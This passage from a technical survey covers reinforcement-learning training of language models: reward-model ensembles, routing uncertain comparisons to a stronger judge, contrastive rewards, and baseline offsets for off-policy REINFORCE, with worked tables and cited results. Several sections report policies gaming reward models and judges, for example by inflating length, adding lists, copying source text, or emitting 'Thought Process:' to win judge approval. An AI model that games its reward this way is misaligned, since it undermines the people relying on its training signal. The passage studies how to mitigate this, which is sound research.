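Averaging treats all errors alike, although overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates because the policy learns to produce whatever is overrated. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models:

- the mean;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization;
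- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores across models, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization.

In the following example, three reward models score four responses, and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| B | 3.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
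| D | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.50 |

One reward model scores response B far higher than the others do. B ranks second when the models' scores are averaged and last under either conservative rule. With the group mean as the baseline, its advantage falls from −0.05 under averaging to about −0.6 under the conservative rules. This prevents an exploit if the high score is wrong, but loses information if the score reflects a real merit that the other models missed.

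Whether a penalty has any effect depends on whether it differs between responses to the same prompt. A penalty that depends only on the prompt cancels like any other shift shared by the group, so deducting 5 points from all four responses because the prompt is unfamiliar would achieve nothing. If the penalty u depends on the response, the expected gradient becomes

E[(r − λu)S] = E[r S] − λE[u S]

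Here E[u S] is the gradient of the expected penalty, so training maximises the mean score minus λ times the average disagreement. This changes the objective and steers the policy toward responses on which the reward models agree. (Using the spread to lower the baseline instead of the reward is a different method.)

The same reasoning applies to the minimum. Suppose that five models make independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance σ² on every response. The minimum is too low by 1.16σ on average, but the baseline removes this shift. The minimum is still a noisier reward than the mean, with a variance of 0.45σ² instead of 0.20σ². It is therefore useful only if the models disagree more about some responses than about others.

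Reward models trained on comparisons pose a further problem because their scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a large spread between models may therefore reflect only different constants. If three models add 0, 5 and 10 to every score for a prompt, the minimum will nearly always come from the first, so the other two have almost no effect. The variance penalty is distorted too, because it depends on which model gives a response a relatively high score as well as on how much the models disagree. A plain average avoids the problem because subtracting the baseline removes the average constant.

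In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with the arbitrary constants in reward models' scores by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. Subtracting each model's group mean before combining the scores would also remove the constants.

### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. It labelled the comparisons used to train five small reward models, and it later scored the policy. The five models were trained on the same data, with only the random seed changed between them. In some runs, the researchers deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong.

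The first test was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt and models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean could still be exploited, so the gold score eventually fell as n rose. The two conservative rules prevented this decline.

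In PPO training, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance substantially. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This is direct evidence that averaging lets a policy move into regions where the models' scores diverge. Four or five models were generally enough, and the two sizes gave similar results.

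Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but disagreed much more when scoring responses from a policy trained against one of them. Models from the same pretraining run tended to make the same mistakes.

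Summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. The mean usually did as well as more conservative ways of combining scores, or better. In PPO training, ensembles from different pretraining runs gave the best trade-off between reward and drift from the starting policy, but overoptimization still occurred with the smallest reward models. The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the smaller ones and may share their biases. Evaluation with a separate language model showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the larger reward model.

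The studies' different designs may explain their different conclusions. In Coste and colleagues' test, the gold model both produced the labels and scored the results, so the labels contained random errors but no systematic ones. In human preference data, a slight preference for long or copied text can bias every model trained on it.

Pretraining several reward models takes a lot of compute, so later work looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one 1.3-billion-parameter network and obtained about the same gold reward in PPO training as with three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which separate sets of small add-on weights (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers. That result fits the formula for the effective number of scorers, because models that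 share more of their weights probably make more similar errors.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A strong judge is usually too slow to score every response. In Xu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, took 1,113 seconds to judge all of RewardBench, ten times as long as their own 8-billion-parameter model. They therefore used R1 only for comparisons where the smaller model was uncertain.

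The smaller model takes two responses as input and estimates the difference in their rewards, which avoids the problem of arbitrary constants. These differences are enough to compute a leave-one-out advantage, which equals the average difference between a response's reward and each of the other rewards. If four responses have rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 3 − 1/3 = 2.67, which is also the average of its differences from the others, 2, 3 and 3.

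The model also outputs a measure of how far a comparison lies from its training data. Xu and colleagues use this distance to measure uncertainty. They exclude uncertainty that arises only because two responses are similar in quality, since a better judge might not resolve it either. When the distance exceeds a threshold, R1 judges which response is better or declares a tie. The difference in reward is then set to a large fixed value in favor of the better response, or to zero for a tie.

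Sending the most uncertain 24% of RewardBench comparisons to R1 raised accuracy from 87.3% to 90.6%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 88.2%. Part of that gap comes from extra computation, because R1 took longer on the uncertain comparisons. In the same running time, R1 could handle a random 42.5% of the comparisons, which raised accuracy to 89.1%.

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of four responses. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks of open-ended requests.

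| Comparisons sent to R1 | How selected | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 24.5 | 22.31 |
| None | – | 28.1 | 25.40 |
| 6.6% | Uncertainty | 28.9 | 26.28 |
| 6.4% | Random | 26.5 | 25.70 |
| 18.3% | Uncertainty | 29.8 | 26.45 |
| 17.5% | Random | 28.5 | 25.98 |

Routing by uncertainty scored highest on both benchmarks, but by small margins. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, random routing of 6.4% tied for the best score. That run did worse on Arena-Hard than the run without a judge, although it used more accurate verdicts. Either the results vary between runs by about as much as the reported gains, or combining large fixed differences with the smaller model's estimates does some harm. Retraining with several seeds and with the verdicts scaled down would distinguish these explanations.

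Sending every rejected response to a second verifier such as TinyV catches false negatives but cannot correct false positives. Routing responses with uncertain scores to a judge can correct both, provided that the first scorer is uncertain when it is wrong. The scorer may be highly confident in an error it learned from its training data, such as a preference for long answers, and the affected responses would then never reach the judge.

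Occasional access to a reliable judge may also be too little to stop an exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which an error-free checker took over at regular intervals. With the checker used every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger. The checker ran on a fixed schedule regardless of uncertainty, so a router that recognised the trigger could do better with fewer calls.

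### Contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, compare each response with earlier ones instead of using more scorers. Before PPO training, they sample k reference responses to each prompt from the starting policy. During training, they subtract the average reference score for that prompt from each new response's reward.

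The average depends only on the prompt, so it is another baseline and would cancel under GRPO or RLOO. PPO's value model can also learn to predict the reduced rewards, which undoes the subtraction. The references may still help by removing differences between prompts that the value model has not yet learned.

Shen and colleagues argue that their method also penalises prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, because the expected contrastive reward is proportional to κ. But κ shrinks the signal in ordinary rewards too, so the subtraction adds no such penalty. If the policy is right with probability p and the reference policy with probability p₀, then with fixed error rates the expected contrastive reward is κ(p − p₀). Their theorem gives a different formula:

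κ × P(the two rewards differ) × (2p − 1)

This formula cannot be right in general. With a perfect scorer and p = p₀ = 0.8, the expected difference is zero, but the formula gives 0.32 × 0.6 ≈ 0.19.

The method did well in their experiments, though the size of the gain depended on the evaluator. The next table shows how often each of two outside reward models scored responses from a contrastively trained Llama 7B higher than responses from one trained with ordinary PPO.

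| Task | UltraRM-13B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 54.4% | 77.2% |
| Summaries | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| Safety | 51.8% | 76.3% |

More reference responses generally helped. On dialogue, the UltraRM win rate rose from 49.2% with one reference to 54.4% with five. This may be because a single reference's score is noisy, and the value model can remove that noise only by memorising it for each prompt.

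A change in reward scale could account for some of the improvement. Shen and colleagues multiply the contrastive rewards by the running mean of the ordinary rewards divided by that of the contrastive rewards. If these means are 2 and 0.5, differences between responses become four times as large, while the drift penalty stays the same. Early in training, the policy is still close to the reference, so the mean contrastive reward is near zero and the multiplier can be very large. An ordinary PPO run with the same multiplier would separate the effect of scale from that of the contrastive rewards.

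### Errors that all scorers share

An ensemble reduces systematic error only to the extent that its members have different biases. Suppose that all five reward models in an ensemble give an undeserved extra point to long responses, and only one does the same for responses containing a list. Averaging their scores reduces the error for lists to 0.2 points but leaves the error for length at one point.

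| Rule | Undeserved reward for a list | Undeserved reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1.00 |

The models agree about length, so there is no disagreement to penalise or to prompt a check by a stronger judge. Response D in the earlier example could be such a case. All three models rated it highly, but that does not show that it is good. In Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

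Eisenstein and colleagues observed the same problem during training. Lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the dialogue data, but in roughly half of the policy's responses after training on an ensemble. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models also rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores did not help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They found the changes by comparing the policy's outputs with the preference data on simple statistics such as length, which requires no additional scorer.

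Judges from different developers can share weaknesses as well. Zhao and colleagues, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, tested judges on responses containing only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. In a training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". If all three judges had to agree, at most 14.6% of these responses would be accepted, whereas averaging the verdicts would still give them a reward of 0.54 on average.

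A second aggregation method in the survey, CARE, models the factors that confound the judges' scores. It outperformed majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two of the phrases that fool judges. Gupta and Joshi note that neither CARE nor the methods Kohli tested have been tried inside reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to exploit new weaknesses.

Using a stronger judge does not guarantee independent errors either. In a study by Liu and colleagues that the survey describes, policies learned to exploit judges that did not use explicit reasoning, at every model size. Policies trained against reasoning judges produced responses that also received undeserved high scores from the separate "gold" judge used for evaluation, and one reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

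## Setting the baseline below the estimated expected reward

Every estimate of V is somewhat wrong, so a trainer may prefer to err on one side. On-policy, the choice of side hardly matters. Moving the baseline from V to V + δ leaves the expected gradient unchanged and, by the excess-variance formula, adds only δ² E[‖S‖²] to the variance. If rewards of 1 and −1 are equally likely, their variance is 1, so δ = −0.1 adds about 1% to the gradient variance. At a 95% success rate, the reward variance is 0.19 and the same offset adds about 5%. Off-policy, the offset changes the expected update, and over many steps it can determine which responses the policy ends up giving.

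### How an offset acts on old samples

Consider a policy with a separate logit for every response. An update that makes a sampled response more likely raises that response's logit and lowers all logits in proportion to their current probabilities. Averaged over samples from an older policy μ, an offset therefore changes the logit of response y in proportion to

−δ (μ(y) − π(y))

On-policy, the two probabilities are equal and the term is zero. Off-policy, a negative δ pulls the policy back toward μ, because responses that have lost probability regain some of it. A positive δ pushes the policy away from μ, and this effect reinforces itself because responses that have gained probability gain more.

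The offset also changes the balance between successes and failures. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compare training methods by the total weight they put on each. Suppose that rewards are 1 and 0, and that a share p of the samples is correct and q = 1 − p is wrong. A baseline of p + δ then gives successes a total weight of p(q − δ) and failures a total weight of q(p + δ). For p = 0.25:

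| Offset δ | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Total weight on successes | Total weight on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.2000 | 0.1500 |
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| +0.05 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.1750 | 0.2250 |

The total weight on successes minus the total weight on failures is always −δ. If δ is negative and its magnitude is greater than p, the baseline falls below zero and even wrong responses get a positive advantage. For example, if every response in a group is wrong, δ = −0.05 gives each one an advantage of 0.05.

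### Where Asymmetric REINFORCE ends up

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the simplest off-policy method. It samples responses from μ and multiplies their score functions by r − V, where V here is any chosen baseline, without importance weights, clipping or a drift penalty. They reasoned that a policy has less to learn from another model's failures than from its own, because it may be unlikely to make the same mistakes.

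For a policy with one logit per response, where training on a fixed μ ends depends on how the baseline V compares with V^μ, the expected observed reward of μ. Let a(y) = μ(y)(r(y) − V), which is large for responses that are common in the data and well rewarded.

- If V is below V^μ, the policy converges to π(y) = (a(y) − τ)/(V^μ − V), with negative values replaced by zero. The cutoff τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected reward is at least as high as that of μ.
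- If V equals V^μ, the policy ends on the response with the largest a(y), or on several if they tie.
- If V is above V^μ, the policy usually ends on a single response, and which one depends on where training started. The result can be worse than μ.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-action example in which the policy can stop choosing the best action. The actions have rewards 0, 0.8 and 1, and μ samples them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so V^μ = 0.58. With V^μ as the baseline, a(y) is 0.132 for the second action and only 0.042 for the best one, which μ rarely samples, so the policy settles on the second action.

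The table applies Arnal and colleagues' formula to other baselines. In each round, the policy trains to convergence and then becomes the new μ, while the baseline stays fixed.

| Baseline | Probabilities after one round | Expected reward after one round | Expected reward after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.23, 0.65, 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.91, 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
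| 0.48 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.58 (V^μ) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The policy keeps the best action only if the baseline is below 0.4, so setting it 0.1 below V^μ is not enough here. Later rounds cannot recover a lost action because the policy never samples it again. Arnal and colleagues prove that such a cutoff exists in general, and that repeated rounds reach the best reward only with a baseline below it.

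A baseline V far below the cutoff slows learning. After the first round, each further round multiplies the odds of the best action against the second-best by (1 − V)/(0.8 − V). This factor is 1.4 for V = 0.3 but only 1.07 for V = −2. At V = −2, the method mostly trains the model to reproduce its own samples.

Arnal and colleagues simulated the same process with 100 actions whose rewards they drew at random between 0 and 1. V^μ was about 0.54. Within a single round, a higher baseline generally gave a higher reward, up to about 0.89, compared with 0.999 for the best action. But the number of surviving actions dropped to one once the baseline reached V^μ. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps each, policies with lower baselines kept improving, while those with baselines at or above V^μ stopped improving. Policies with baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 also ended with lower rewards than those with baselines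 of 0.5 or less, so a margin of about 0.04 below V^μ was enough here to avoid most of the loss.

### Tests on Llama and Qwen

Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They sampled eight responses per problem and used the group's mean reward plus δ as the baseline. They gave the model generating the responses new weights only every 250 gradient steps, so most updates used samples from an outdated policy.

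With negative offsets, training was stable, and training accuracy tended to rise as δ approached zero. Test accuracy showed the same trend, but more weakly. At δ = 0 and above, accuracy collapsed, sooner for larger offsets. Runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and with 142,000 harder problems supported the same conclusions.

The clearest evidence comes from 14 further runs with the Llama 8B model. All seven runs with δ = 0 collapsed, while Arnal and colleagues found training more stable in the seven with δ = −0.1. The runs differed only in the offset, so this comparison isolates the baseline's effect better than most experiments in earlier sections. However, it tests an extreme case, since π and μ have much less time to diverge with the usual one to four gradient steps per batch.

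With δ = −0.1, the method also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, although Arnal and colleagues call for more tests before drawing firm conclusions. Clipping may explain part of the gap. GRPO clips in the same way as PPO, and in a similar experiment, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO made little progress because most samples soon fell outside its clipping range and stopped contributing to the gradient.

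### What an offset of −0.1 means

An offset has the same units as the reward, so it has to be rescaled when the reward is. Arnal and colleagues suggest δ ≈ −0.1 for rewards of 1 and −1, which are two points apart. The equivalent is −0.05 for rewards of 1 and 0, and −0.5 for Tulu 3's rewards of 10 and 0. A learned reward model's scores have no natural scale, so a trainer would have to express the offset as a fraction of the typical spread within a group. When rewards of 1 and −1 are equally likely, for example, an offset of −0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation.

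The sign of δ is also easy to get wrong. Decugis and colleagues list the method among those that put more weight on failures, which would require a positive δ. But Arnal and colleagues recommend a negative δ, which puts more weight on successes.

If the trainer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the offset's effect depends on whether it is added before or after the division. An offset added afterwards is measured in standard deviations. When one response in eight is correct and rewards are 1 and −1, the standard deviation is 0.66, so an offset of −0.1 equals only −0.066 in reward units. An offset added before the division keeps its size relative to the rewards, but it can produce very large advantages in groups where all rewards are equal. If the small constant added to the standard deviation is 0.0001, the same offset gives every response in such a group an advantage of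 1,000.

Some training algorithms cancel the offset as a side effect. Xu and Ding's SPO, for example, subtracts the batch's mean advantage after applying the baseline, which removes any constant shift. Adding 0.1 to every reward does not have the same effect as lowering the baseline, because the group mean also rises by 0.1 and cancels the change.

### How noise changes the right margin

A noisier estimate of V calls for a larger offset with some baselines, but not with the group mean. In a group of G responses, the advantages r − (group mean + δ) add up to −Gδ, whatever the rewards are. With eight responses and δ = −0.05, they add up to 0.4 whether the rewards happen to be high or low, and even if many of them are wrong because of verifier errors.

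The same holds for the expected update. When groups are sampled from μ, using the group mean as the baseline gives an expected update exactly (G − 1)/G times the one V^μ would give, even off-policy. Sampling noise therefore does not raise the effective baseline above V^μ, and a group mean without an offset stays exactly at the threshold for any group size.

Random verifier errors make a fixed offset stronger. They multiply the average reward difference between right and wrong responses by the signal factor κ but do not change δ, so an offset of δ acts like an offset of δ/κ with a perfect verifier. For the strict verifier of earlier sections, with κ = 0.55, an offset of −0.05 acts like −0.09. Enlarging the offset because the verifier is noisy would slow learning further, since the noise has already strengthened the offset's effect.

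A baseline from past rewards or a value model is different, because its error can put it above V^μ. Take the earlier running average with an update rate of 0.2, applied to a policy that solves a problem 28% of the time under the strict verifier. V^μ is about 0.20. While the policy improves, lag keeps the running average too low by 0.055 on average, but its sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.13. Treating that noise as normally distributed:

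| Offset | Average baseline | Chance that the baseline exceeds V^μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 34% |
| −0.05 | 0.10 | 21% |
| −0.16 | −0.01 | 5% |

An offset large enough to make overshooting rare brings the average baseline down to about zero. Rejected responses then get almost no weight, and the method becomes supervised fine-tuning on accepted responses. Allowing some overshoots may be better because a language model shares its parameters across prompts, so errors in opposite directions on different prompts can partly cancel.

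Errors that recur in the same direction are more dangerous. A value model that overestimates the expected reward on a type of problem pushes the policy away from μ on every such prompt. A running average lags behind the current expected reward, so it is too high when the policy gets worse. In off-policy training, this could speed up a collapse that has already begun.

### Lower-confidence-bound baselines

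A trainer could set the margin from the uncertainty of each estimate instead of using one constant:

b = V̂ − k × (standard error of V̂)

Here V̂ is the estimate and k sets the degree of caution. Prompts with little history would get a baseline well below V̂, and this margin would shrink as evidence accumulated. It is unclear whether anyone has published a test of such a baseline in language-model training. Arnal and colleagues used constant offsets, so their results do not show whether a margin that varies with uncertainty would do better.

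Lowering the baseline works best with a running average or a value model. For a group mean, the standard error measures noise that does not move the effective baseline, so there is little reason to correct for it. A standard error from the same group also depends on the reward of the response being evaluated, which breaks the independence condition for on-policy training. When successes are rare, for example, a success widens the group's spread, which lowers its own baseline and raises its own advantage. Computing the standard error from the other responses avoids this dependence.

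The spread of a reward-model ensemble is also a doubtful basis for choosing how far to lower the baseline. The threshold V^μ is defined in terms of the rewards used in training. If these are the ensemble's average scores, the group mean estimates V^μ however much the individual models' scores differ. An ensemble of value models would be more relevant, since its members differ in their estimates of V itself.

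Subtracting uncertainty from the reward, as a spread penalty does, lowers the advantage of a response whose reward is uncertain. Subtracting it from the baseline instead raises the advantage of every response to a prompt whose expected reward is uncertain, including responses that the scorer has overrated. The lower baseline limits how far the policy moves from μ, but it does not protect against false positives.

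### Pessimism or regularisation?

Yao and colleagues explain the benefit of the offset by splitting the loss into two parts. The first is ordinary REINFORCE with the group mean as the baseline. The second is −|δ| times the average of log π(y) over the sampled responses, which is |δ| times the loss for supervised fine-tuning on all of them, right and wrong. With many samples, this part equals |δ| times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from μ to π, plus a constant. Lowering the baseline therefore adds a penalty for moving away from μ, the policy that produced the data.

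On this view, other forms of regularisation should help too. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with outdated samples. REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline collapsed, but a version with PPO-style clipping did about as well as GRPO. Removing the importance weights from the clipped version made almost no difference. If clipping already prevents collapse, an offset may add little in trainers that use clipping. Arnal and colleagues left combining the offset with importance ratios and drift penalties to future work.

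The penalty's drawback is that it makes the policy imitate failures as well as successes. Yao and colleagues tried giving more weight to high-reward responses, which produces a similar penalty that favours those responses. On a large set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached higher rewards this way than with GRPO, at a similar distance from the initial model.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) offers another explanation from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of samples. In that setting, a policy can look good only because the data contain no evidence against it. The usual remedy, called pessimism, is to assume the worst about whatever the data do not cover.

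Their guarantee for the group mean without an offset requires the data to cover every policy that training could choose. With a lower baseline, they prove that the learned policy does nearly as well as any single policy that the data cover well. The proof treats training as a game in which an opponent picks a reward function that fits the observed scores but is as unfavourable as possible to the policy, and the policy maximises its reward under that function. The policy therefore gains nothing from responses that look good only because nobody sampled them.

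This result concerns a method that includes a drift penalty in the reward, which Arnal and colleagues' method lacks. At the best policy, the penalised reward is the same for every response, so all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. Without the penalty, an off-policy update with a group-mean baseline would change even the best policy, because failed responses sampled from earlier policies would still contribute to the update.

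The offset in Cao and colleagues' theorem is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. For 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, it is about 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 1. This is less than a tenth of Arnal and colleagues' offset on the same scale, though the constants in such proofs are not meant as settings for a real run. The theorem also assumes that observed rewards are correct. Because the opponent has to fit the observed scores, this kind of pessimism protects against missing data but not against a verifier's mistakes.

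Both explanations depend on the same extra term in the update, but they suggest different rules for choosing δ. If the offset makes up for missing data, it should shrink as the dataset grows. If it restrains a policy that has moved away from μ, it should grow with the number of steps between refreshes, as Arnal and colleagues' theory also implies. Varying dataset size and refresh interval separately could show which rule works better.

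### Reducing the weight of old failures

Le Roux and colleagues object to lowering the baseline because stability is guaranteed only when the baseline is as low as the lowest reward, and failures then contribute nothing to the update. Arnal and colleagues' theorem may be consistent with this. It proves that the probabilities converge for any baseline below V^μ, but if the baseline is above the lowest reward, some logits keep growing forever. This is harmless when each response has its own logit, but it might damage a network that shares parameters across responses. A small offset may therefore only delay instability.

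Their alternative, TOPR, gives successes their full weight and multiplies the weight of each failure by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. If the policy has become ten times less likely to produce a wrong answer, that answer counts a tenth as much. A failure's contribution to the gradient therefore shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to produce it, so it doesn't push the policy indefinitely.

With this protection, the best baseline turned out to be high. Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with rewards of 1 and −1 and varied the baseline c. They described each setting by the effective share of successes, which is the fraction of the total weight that falls on correct responses, before the reduction for old failures:

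p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c))

On both GSM8K and MATH, accuracy was highest when this share was between 10% and 20%, and it fell markedly above 50%. A baseline equal to the expected reward, c = 2p − 1, always gives a share of 50%. For p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0. An offset of −0.1 then gives a share of 55%, while shares of 10% to 20% require a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8. The best baseline for TOPR is thus far above V^μ, in the range where Arnal and colleagues' unprotected method collapsed.

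Training on successes alone was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR with all the data. In another experiment, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the dataset with randomly chosen wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. A policy can evidently learn a lot from off-policy failures if the method limits the damage that outdated ones do. A conservative offset is simpler, since it changes one number and needs no probability ratios, but it gives up some of the information in those failures.

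### Raising the baseline instead

CoRPO raises the baseline instead. Garg and colleagues were concerned with graded rewards, where one wrong answer can score higher than another. Suppose four wrong solutions score −3, −3, −3 and −1, and a correct solution would score at least 0. The group mean is −2.5, so the last solution gets an advantage of +1.5 even though it is wrong. A conservative offset of −0.1 would increase this to +1.6. CoRPO raises the baseline to the pass mark, here 0, so the advantages are −3, −3, −3 and −1.

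This matters less on-policy than it appears to. The solution that scores −1 still has an advantage two points higher than the others, and the expected gradient still favours it, because replacing a −3 with a −1 raises the average reward. Only a different reward could change that preference. CoRPO does change the update from each small batch. It pushes probability away from all the sampled wrong answers and toward responses the policy did not sample, much as high baselines did in the bandit experiments of Chung and colleagues.

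According to Arnal and colleagues' results, a baseline above the group mean is risky in off-policy training. CoRPO may have avoided this problem because Garg and colleagues built on verl's implementation of GRPO, in which clipping probably kept the policy close to its samples. Garg and colleagues also advise against setting the pass mark far above the average reward on problems of medium difficulty, since this would slow learning.

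Decugis and colleagues tested the balance between successes and failures more directly. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems and divided the weight on failures by a constant, which they call δ although it is not an offset. Extra weight on successes made entropy collapse. Extra weight on failures kept entropy high and sped up early learning, but rewards later declined and the answers became less varied. In these runs, the change in the model's parameters collapsed toward a single direction, and up to 90% of it was in the output layer, compared with less than 10% in balanced runs.

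These entropy results are the opposite of what Arnal and colleagues found, which was that entropy fell faster with a higher baseline. The age of the samples is a likely reason for the difference. When training is close to on-policy, the likeliest responses are sampled most often, so a high baseline pushes them down most, which can preserve variety. When the samples are old, a high baseline pushes down responses in proportion to their probabilities under the older policy. The freed probability then goes mainly to responses that are already likely under the current policy, which can reduce variety.
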